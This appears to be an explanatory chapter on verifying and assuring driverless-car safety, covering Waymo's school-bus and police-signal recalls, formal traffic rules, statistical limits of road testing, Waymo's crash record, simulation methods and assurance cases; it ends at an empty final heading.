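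Austin's school district released video of 19 school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations. NHTSA began investigating in October. Waymo updated the software in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it reported a recall of 3,067 driving systems.

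Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations had another cause, drew no citation or were missed by Waymo's analysis. So the new software could have fully corrected the priority without ending the violations.

The incidents continued, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. Five occurred in about eight weeks, compared with 19 in the previous twelve, although the later period included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. In the 12 January incident, the car had asked a human about the signals and received a wrong answer, which is a different problem from the one in the recall report.

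Both districts asked Waymo not to operate while students were travelling to and from school (Education Week, 2026). The company had already refused Texas officials' request to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. This is a serious sign, but it does not prove that the update failed, because the faulty release was on the road for about three months, while almost a year had passed since the update. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate because the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says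 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That period includes the summer holidays. A lack of citations also does not rule out violations, since Waymo found the event of 22 September 2025 through its own monitoring and nobody issued a citation for it.

Waymo often compares its cars with human drivers. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. People do this often, and the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's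 *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 violations were equal to about 0.3 per cent of that number. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

The district instead compared Waymo with others who had been cited. An assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that about 98 per cent of those who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's repeated violations were unusual by that standard. Neither comparison is fair, though, because a fleet meets far more school buses than one person does. A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of encounters with stopped buses, which NHTSA asked Waymo for in December 2025.

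Even a favourable rate would not settle the legal question, because the Texas law does not excuse a driver who obeys it more often than average. Its penalties are also written for human drivers. Fines rise for a repeat offence within five years, and a court can suspend the offender's licence for up to six months. It is unclear how either penalty should apply to a company whose cars all run the same software.

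### Police hand signals

In November 2026, Waymo also filed a recall concerning junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reported that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Rivers reported that the company had finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before the filing, and that the recall appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet.

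Neither account explains what was wrong with the software, but a simple mistake in a formula could cause a failure of this kind. Compare

G (hand_says_stop → stopped)

G (hand_says_stop → (stopped W hand_says_go))

Under the top formula, the duty to stay stopped ends as soon as the cameras lose sight of the raised hand. Under the other formula, it lasts until the officer signals the car to go, so the car will wait forever if the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves. The engineers need to add the officer's departure to the conditions that release the car, but for the first few seconds an officer who has left may look the same on camera as one standing behind a lorry.

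Police directions also override other rules. The Texas code, for example, makes an exception for them in its sections on stop signs and emergency vehicles. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person directing traffic is not an officer, or if the diversion leads to a highway that the car is not allowed to use. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a legal one. When he first encountered a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave across a freeway with their lights on to hold back traffic, he knew of no rule for it but guessed that he should stay behind, whereas a Waymo car in a similar situation tried to get past.

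### Social and ethical rules

Some researchers write such expectations down as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. A group of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists centred on the University of York developed the method. They start from broad principles such as privacy and autonomy, and work out with the people affected what each one requires of a particular machine. In one of their examples, a care robot should open the curtains when its user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. But if the user is very distressed, it should open them even then. Each exception defeats the instruction before it, much as r₂ defeats r₁ in the solid line example.

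Software can translate these rules into a formal language that expresses time limits, then check them for problems such as conflicts. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within a minute of a request, and another requires it to keep them closed for ten minutes after the user starts to undress. A checker would find that the rules conflict if the user starts to undress at noon and asks for the curtains to be opened at 12:01, because the robot must open them by 12:02 but keep them closed until 12:10. The checker can also find redundant rules. For example, "call for help within five minutes of a fall" adds nothing if another rule already requires a call within two.

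Such a check reveals a conflict between privacy and autonomy but does not resolve it. The user, the family and the care home may each want it resolved differently, and a set of rules can be consistent because the people who wrote them consulted only one of these parties.

In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues used model checking to verify an agent that ranks its ethical principles. When no plan satisfies all of them, software lists the principles each available plan would violate, and the agent chooses the plan whose violations are least serious. In one of their examples, an unmanned aircraft runs short of fuel and could land on a busy road or in a field of cattle. If harm to people ranks as worse than harm to animals, it chooses the field. The researchers proved that the agent violates a principle only if it believes every alternative is worse. The proof takes the ranking as given, so it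 would also hold for an agent that put cattle above people.

### Vague terms and the case for writing them down

A proof that a car's decisions satisfy the school-bus formulas guarantees only that, given the facts as the car perceives them, it obeys the engineers' interpretation of the law, which may differ from a court's.

Many traffic rules use words with no exact meaning. Other sections of the Texas code require a speed that is "reasonable under the existing conditions", or "due regard" for everyone's safety. A driver who turns left must give way to an oncoming vehicle close enough to be "an immediate hazard". Suppose an oncoming car, 70 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, will arrive in 4.7 seconds. The turn is legal if the engineers define a hazard as any vehicle less than four seconds away, but illegal if they choose five seconds.

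A court can judge a manoeuvre after its outcome is known, but a controller has to apply its threshold beforehand. For instance, if a driver passes a yield sign without stopping and then hits a vehicle in the junction, Texas law treats the collision as prima facie evidence that the driver failed to yield.

Norms also differ between places and change over time. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its cars treat school buses differently in different locations. The Texas Legislature has amended its school-bus law three times since 1995, and changed its rule on approaching emergency vehicles in 2019 and 2023. After each amendment, engineers have to revise the formula and repeat the proof. In a 2017 study of Dutch traffic law, the legal scholar Henry Prakken treated such changes as a problem for law-abiding vehicles, along with vagueness, exceptions and the need for common sense.

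Some critics conclude that such matters should remain with human judgement. Legislators write "reasonable" because they cannot list every case in advance, and any fixed number will be wrong in some of them. A fleet repeats the same mistake at every junction, whereas a human driver with poor judgement makes isolated ones. The critics also question whether engineers have the authority to decide that four seconds is enough, since engineers, unlike legislators, are not elected.

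The opposing argument is that a driverless car has a threshold whether or not anyone writes it down. A neural network trained on human driving will also turn in front of some cars and wait for others, but nobody can look up the threshold it uses. Engineers who write the number down still make a political choice, but regulators, school districts and other road users can at least find the number and object to it before someone gets hurt.

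This reply seems stronger for the decisions a car makes many times a day, because software will make them in any case. Calling a human for each one is impractical, and the assistant who answered "No" in January only had to settle a simple factual question. The reply is weaker for rare situations such as a rolling roadblock, which nobody may have thought to write a rule for. A written threshold also need not replace later judgement. A regulator could require at least five seconds for a left turn, and a court could still find that five seconds was too short on an icy road.

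## How much testing is enough

Engineers can prove that a car keeps to a four-second threshold for left turns, but the proof does not show how often such turns end in a crash. Developers can estimate that rate by driving the complete car on real roads and counting the crashes. But serious crashes are rare, so a short record without any is only weak evidence that the rate is low.

### The zero-failure bound

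Suppose deaths occur at a constant rate of λ per mile and independently of each other. The probability that a fleet drives n miles without a death is then

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ exp(−λn)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below a benchmark λ₀, developers need a record so long that a fleet with rate λ₀ would have only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. Setting exp(−λ₀n) equal to 0.05 gives

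n = −ln(0.05)/λ₀ ≈ 3.0/λ₀

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance is 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

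These figures are the best case. Each death during the test raises the number of miles needed to show the same thing:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring a fleet's death rate takes far more driving than showing that the rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and record about 96 deaths, to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent. A fleet that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference, according to their formula for comparing two rates.

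They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That is still true, even though a fleet can now cover the required distance. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, which adds up to 275 million in less than 16 months. But they drive those miles on public roads, mostly as a commercial service, so the evidence about deaths arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

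### Very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. A common target for the most critical flight software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could demonstrate such a rate by testing. By the formula above, a demonstration would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running continuously. The benchmark for cars is much less strict, at about 270 deaths in a billion hours of driving at 25 mph.

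Butler and Finelli also considered whether several independently written versions of a program could together reach the target. As with two sensors, this depends on whether the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take about as much testing as confirming the original claim.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little a clean record predicts by itself. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at the start and a system then runs for n hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another m hours without failing is

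n/(n + m)

When m equals n, this is one half. So if all we know about a fleet is that it has driven 275 million miles without a death, we should expect an even chance of at least one death in the next 275 million. For a 99 per cent chance of no deaths, the fleet would need to have already driven 99 times the distance ahead without one.

### Adding prior evidence

Assessors usually have evidence beyond the test results, which may include proofs about the car's decisions, simulation results and the record of earlier versions. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results by starting from a probability for each possible failure rate and updating it. But when failures are rare, the starting probabilities can largely determine the answer, and few people can justify a complete set of them.

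Littlewood and colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this problem. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in 2019. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example a probability θ that the fatality rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then assumes the least favourable starting probabilities that agree with this statement. For a record without deaths, the least favourable case is that the rate is either exactly ε or just above the benchmark λ₀. After n miles, the confidence that the fleet meets the benchmark is at least

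θ exp(−εn) / [θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−λ₀n)]

Suppose the target is a tenth of the human rate. The miles needed for 95 per cent confidence are then:

| Prior probability of meeting the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 524 million |
| 0.5 | 300 million |
| 0.9 | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence can replace about 200 million miles of driving. With weak evidence, the method requires a longer test than the zero-failure bound does, because it accounts for the remaining doubt. Justifying the 0.9 is the hard part. A proof about the car's decisions supports such a figure only as far as the proof's assumptions hold on the road.

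A single death can also reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. The least favourable assumption is then that a fleet that meets the target never kills anyone, and the death rules out such a fleet. To avoid this result, assessors must also state a lowest plausible death rate above zero, on the grounds that no car on a public road is perfectly safe.

### Waymo's record and its benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. The company publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages, and the intervals treat the human benchmark as exact:

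| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals reflect chance. If Waymo's true risk were high enough to produce 8.8 serious crashes on average over this distance, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of three or fewer. If it were low enough to produce 0.6 on average, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more. Compared with 58, these limits are reductions of 85 and 99 per cent.

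Errors in the benchmark are a separate matter, and no such interval covers them. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Three further choices matter:

- **Unreported crashes.** Human drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, according to a national estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.
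- **Location.** Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its own cars drive most. Dense districts have higher crash rates, so this usually raises the benchmark.
- **Vehicles or crashes.** If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. Waymo counts crashed vehicles on both sides. Comparing its cars with the number of human crashes would make them look almost twice as bad, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

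The company cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this might bias the comparison against Waymo if its cars do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do.

### What the record says about deaths

At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars during these miles. On 19 January 2025, a car rear-ended a Waymo at high speed at a red light in San Francisco, causing a six-car pile-up that killed one person, according to SegmentFault. On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Another car then struck the rider and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). A man also died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the figures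 cover. Police said a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Waymo did not start the crash in any of these accounts. These crashes still count in a comparison of rates, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, below the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the fleet could be far safer than human drivers or more than twice as deadly.

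Such small counts can mislead. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, who divided the 127 million miles that Waymo had then driven by the same two fatal crashes. The result, one per 64 million miles, was worse than the US average of about one death per 80 million. If no other death occurred by June 2026, the same division gives one per 136 million, which is better than average, but neither result is strong evidence.

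A closer comparison counts vehicles in fatal crashes. For human drivers in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, the rate was about 2.2 per 100 million miles between 2021 and 2024. At that rate, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would be expected to have about six, and would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars are safer, but the comparison is rough because the cities and years do not match exactly.

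Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Zipper reports that Carnegie Mellon safety expert Philip Koopman estimates about 2 billion miles would allow a clear comparison. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need over eight more years to reach that total.

### Independent analyses

The strongest independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same areas. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers therefore read every incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of the 736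 incidents in their sample, which included other companies, only 22 per cent met or might have met this standard.

On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its injury crash rate was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32). The injury result agrees with Waymo's own, which is reassuring because the study used a different method and did not correct for unreported human crashes. The study found no deaths, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, too few for a clear comparison with human drivers (ratio 1.19, interval 0.38 to 3.69).

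For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, whereas Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Location probably explains much of the rest, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's weighting seems fairer in principle, but the size of its safety advantage in the city depends heavily on it. Waymo's injury rate there is still about 76 per cent lower than the IIHS benchmark.

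Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because fewer people can be hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample, 31 had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes across several companies and found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of those with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. But they cannot explain most of Waymo's overall advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and airbag crashes also fell by 82 per cent.

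Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined the 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of the possible mistakes by Waymo involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car not qualified for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

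Nothing touched the Waymo in that crash. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes involving contact with its vehicle, to match police data, so it would exclude this one even if it included freeways. The human benchmark also omits drivers who cause a crash without being hit, and nobody knows whether these omissions favor Waymo or the human drivers more.

Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which is another reason for caution. Jang used a language model to determine from these descriptions which vehicle struck the other. Data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Human readers may do better, but the IIHS researchers and Understanding AI relied on the same kind of description.

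### New software and new cities

Waymo's totals combine many software versions. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because an update can make a car more dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that researchers routinely group versions of a safety technology, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each to draw firm conclusions.

Both points have merit, and which one matters more depends on whether the outcome is deaths or serious crashes. Suppose a release drives 4 million miles a week for eight weeks. If nobody dies in those 32 million miles, the zero-failure bound shows only that the death rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the benchmark. Serious crashes are more informative because they happen more often. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about seven in 32 million miles, so 14 million miles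 without one would be enough to show that the release has a lower serious-crash rate than they do.

But a release can be safer than human drivers and still be worse than the version it replaced. At Waymo's average rate, 32 million miles would produce about 0.35 serious crashes. If an update doubled the risk, the expected number would be 0.7, but the most likely number would still be zero. Companies therefore need evidence from before the release, or warning signs that occur more often than serious crashes, such as hard braking and minor collisions.

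Moving to another city raises a similar problem. Insurers deal with limited experience by using a credibility weight Z between 0 and 1:

estimate = Z × (the city's own record) + (1 − Z) × (the average elsewhere)

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calculated how much weight each city's own data should get in its estimate. Even for four cities where Waymo had driven about 116 million miles in total, the weights were only 0.12 to 0.46, so most of each estimate came from the other cities. A new city has no data of its own, so its weight is zero and its estimate depends entirely on how closely it resembles the old ones. Jang calculated that the paper's method for learning these resemblances would show a detectable advantage only with about twelve cities.

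In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough to show a statistically significant difference in injury crashes, with Waymo having 86 per cent fewer than the benchmark. It had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2, and a fleet with their risk would have none 30 per cent of the time. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the consistency across cities supports Waymo's conclusions. That is reasonable for cities like the existing five, but the consistency is weaker evidence for places with snow, which Waymo's data and benchmark barely cover.

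### Faster roads and uneventful violations

The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so the 95 and 82 per cent figures do not apply to the driving involved in the recalls over closed lanes. Even on ordinary streets, Waymo's cars and human drivers may use a different mix of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, considers the comparison with human driving unfair for this reason, according to Zipper.

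Crash statistics also omit violations that do not cause a crash. When the Jaguar in Austin passed the school bus in January 2026, the drive still counted toward the fleet's crash-free mileage. A company could halve its injury rate while breaking this law more often.

Finally, the record reflects the performance of the cars together with the remote assistants who help them. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information about this help. If a company reduced the number of assistants per car, its earlier record might no longer predict its performance.

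### Choosing scenarios

Most miles on the road are uneventful and reveal little about how a car handles danger. In a simulator, developers can choose which situations to test. They describe each scenario by features such as the weather, the speed of the car ahead and the position of a pedestrian, then measure what share of the possible combinations they have tested.

Testing every combination of feature values quickly becomes impractical, since ten features with five values each give nearly 10 million. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, for example "heavy rain" with "pedestrian behind a van", which takes a few dozen well-chosen runs. This finds faults that two features cause together, but it can miss faults that arise only when three features combine.

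Past crashes are another source of scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the mistakes that people make, but Liu told Zipper that about 95 per cent of the situations in which driverless cars crash or disengage are routine for humans. A collection of human crashes will therefore contain few of these situations.

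Developers can estimate how much their list of scenarios leaves out. Suppose they sort 10,000 hazardous events from the road into types, and 200 of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate puts the probability that the next event is of a new type at about 200/10,000, or 2 per cent. The estimate applies only while the roads and traffic stay the same, and it does not measure how dangerous the new types will be.

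### Importance sampling

A coverage figure ignores how often each scenario occurs, so even a high one doesn't tell us the crash rate. Importance sampling can estimate that rate by simulating dangerous events more often than they really happen, then weighting each result to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and gently in the rest, and the driverless car crashes in 1 per cent of the hard cases and none of the gentle ones. The probability of a crash in any encounter is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. An ordinary simulation needs about 10 million runs to produce 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the probability to within about 10 per cent.

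Now let the simulator choose hard braking half the time:

1. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 involve hard braking, and about 100 of these end in a crash.
2. Hard braking is 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
3. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, which is again 1 in 100,000.

The precision is the same with 500 times fewer runs, but the testers had to know where the danger was. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 100,000 gentle cases, perhaps because of glare. The true crash probability is then about twice as high. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 gentle runs ends in a crash, and the testers then report half the true risk with apparently good precision. If one of those runs does end in a crash, that crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to more than five times the true value.

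### Searching for failures

Adaptive methods use the results of earlier runs to find dangerous cases. One of them, called splitting, divides a rare event into steps. A crash with a probability of one in a million might be divided into six steps, each bringing the cars closer together and each with a probability of 0.1 once the previous step has occurred. The simulator runs 1,000 cases, starts the next 1,000 from those that pass the first step, and repeats. These 6,000 runs can estimate the crash probability, 0.1⁶, to within about 23 per cent at best. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy.

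Other methods look only for failures. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the surroundings and receives a reward for causing a failure, which is larger if the failure is more plausible. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues used this method to find near collisions in simulations of ACAS X, the family of aircraft systems that includes ACAS Xu. Engineers can repair the faults the method finds, but they cannot estimate a failure rate from the results. If 50 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, that reflects how well the program searches rather than how often crashes happen in traffic.

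Shuo Feng, Liu and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around the test car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were likely to matter, and to drive normally otherwise. Most moments of driving carry no information about crashes, so they removed those from the training data and the program learned only from critical ones. They then weighted the results to correct for the extra danger. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speed-up applied to the zero-failure test, its 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000.

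They also tested a real car on a track while a computer added virtual traffic around it. This tests the car's actual steering and brakes, but virtual vehicles don't test its cameras the way solid ones do. The speed-up also depends on a model of how people normally drive. If real drivers cut in more often than the model assumes, the weights and the estimated crash rate will be wrong.

### Testing the simulator

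Developers therefore have to test the simulator too. They can drive a manoeuvre on a track, reproduce it in simulation and compare the stopping distances, the timing of the car's decisions and the errors its detectors make. They can also compare simulated traffic with recordings they did not use to build the model. The simulation should match rare but observable events, such as cars passing within half a second of a collision, and not just the average speed.

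A more demanding test is to publish a forecast before a release and compare it with what happens. Suppose a simulator predicts 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles, or six over the next 20 million miles. If 14 occur, either the simulator is wrong or something very unlikely has happened, since 14 or more crashes would occur less than once in 250 trials if the predicted rate were correct.

This works for events that are common enough to count. For deaths, developers must assume that a simulator that predicts minor crashes correctly also predicts the worst ones, although these may have different causes. Even a small chance that this assumption is wrong can add more risk than the simulator calculates. Suppose a simulation estimates one death per billion miles, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it omits a hazard that kills someone every 100,000 miles. That possibility adds an expected ten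 deaths per billion miles, ten times the simulator's estimate. More runs of the same simulator would not reduce that figure, but driving on real roads without encountering the hazard would, because a hazard that deadly would soon appear if it existed.

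## Assurance cases and what regulators accept

Proofs, road miles and simulator forecasts support different claims about a car, and no formula combines them. Developers can bring them together in an assurance case. They start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until they can support each directly with evidence. Anyone who doubts the broad claim can trace the argument to the step that seems weak.

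Many developers draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Habli, a safety researcher there, traces such notations largely to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic from 1958. Toulmin studied arguments that make a conclusion reasonable without strictly proving it, and most safety arguments are of this sort. GSN has five main symbols:

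| Part | Symbol | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | A statement that is true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the argument divides a claim into narrower ones |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition or limit that the claim depends on |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the argument relies on but does not support |
| Evidence | Circle | A reference to a proof, test result or review |

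In GSN, "goal" means a claim, not the goal that people give a car. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context and assumptions. A diamond under a claim means nobody has supported it yet.

### A case for yielding to pedestrians

Suppose a company wants to claim that its car yields to pedestrians in its operating domain. It can reuse the earlier braking example, in which the car stops in time as long as its distance estimates are within 2 metres of the truth. Part of the case might look like this, with invented failure rates:

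| Label | Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Claim | In its operating domain, the car yields to pedestrians in all but 2 of 10,000 encounters | G2 to G8 |
| C1 | Context | The domain is mapped streets without snow, at up to 10 m/s | |
| C2 | Context | "Yields" means stopping at least 2 m short of anyone in the car's path | |
| S1 | Strategy | Follow an encounter from sensing to braking, then look for what this leaves out | |
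| G2 | Claim | If the car believes that someone in its path is within 14 m, it brakes fully | **Proved** by model checking |
| G3 | Claim | If G2, G4 and G5 hold in an encounter, the car stops at least 2 m short | **Proved** by calculation |
| G4 | Claim | Perception reports everyone in the path, to within 2 m, in all but 1 of 10,000 encounters | **Measured** on labelled recordings |
| G5 | Claim | The brakes deliver 5 m/s² in all but 1 of 100,000 encounters | **Measured** on a track and in service |
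| G6 | Claim | The car is outside its domain without detecting it in at most 1 of 20,000 encounters | **Measured** by checking past trips |
| G7 | Claim | The definition in C2 matches what the law requires and pedestrians expect | **Judged** by lawyers and road users |
| G8 | Claim | The list of hazards leaves out nothing important | **Judged** by safety engineers |
| A1 | Assumption | People come into view at least 12 m ahead and do not walk towards the car | |
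| A2 | Assumption | The software in the car is the version that the engineers checked | |

If the assumptions and the judged claims hold, the two proofs leave only three ways to fail, and the probability of failure is at most the sum of the three measured rates, whether or not the failures are independent. That sum is 1.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit in G1. Supporting G4 takes about 30,000 representative encounters without a violation, according to the zero-failure formula. If the company is 95 per cent confident of each rate, its confidence that all three are right could be as low as 85 per cent.

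The sum leaves out the judged claims, because nobody can measure how often a definition of yielding is wrong. It also leaves out A1. If people step out less than 12 metres ahead in 1 of every 500 encounters, the car could fail to yield 20 times in 10,000, which is ten times the limit. A1 may be false, but a reviewer can question it because it is written down.

### Methods for learned components and whole systems

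G4 is the hardest of the measured claims to support, because it concerns a neural network. In 2021, researchers at York published a method for such claims called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages:

1. Developers describe what the network does in the system and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. They turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the network, such as locating each pedestrian to within 2 metres.
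3. They decide what data they need and check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the network and justify their choices.
5. They verify it with data that the training team has not used.
6. They install it and check that it still meets its requirements in the complete system.

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a GSN template that the company fills in with the details. To complete the data pattern, for instance, the company would have to justify the share of night-time images in its data.

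*SACE*, also from the University of York, gives guidance for complete systems, with patterns for an autonomous system in a complex environment. It begins with the operating context and the hazardous scenarios that can arise there, and one stage covers what the system does outside that context. Under *SACE*, G6 would become a whole branch of the argument, including how the car detects that it has left its domain and what it does next.

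In 2025, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues combined both methods with an ethical argument. They call the result BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded, and intend it for general AI models as well. It covers who bears the risks and who benefits. This matters for G4 because a detector could meet the average rate while missing wheelchair users ten times as often as other pedestrians.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is more like a long checklist. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including many pitfalls that developers tend to overlook, but it does not set a maximum crash rate. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* explains that the standard also covers infrastructure, tools and a company's safety culture, whereas ISO 5083 concentrates on how to design, verify and validate the driving system.

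Waymo published its approach to assurance cases in 2023. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and Waymo divides hazards into those from the system's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. The last group would include a backlog of requests to remote assistants. Waymo has not published the full case with its evidence, so outsiders can assess the method but not whether the argument succeeds.

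*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) continues this work with a way of judging a case from the bottom up. For each claim, assessors score whether the company has a suitable written procedure and whether it has followed that procedure. They score the state of the evidence separately. A claim can score well on all three and still be false, for example if the written procedure calls for too few recordings at night.

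### Keeping a case up to date

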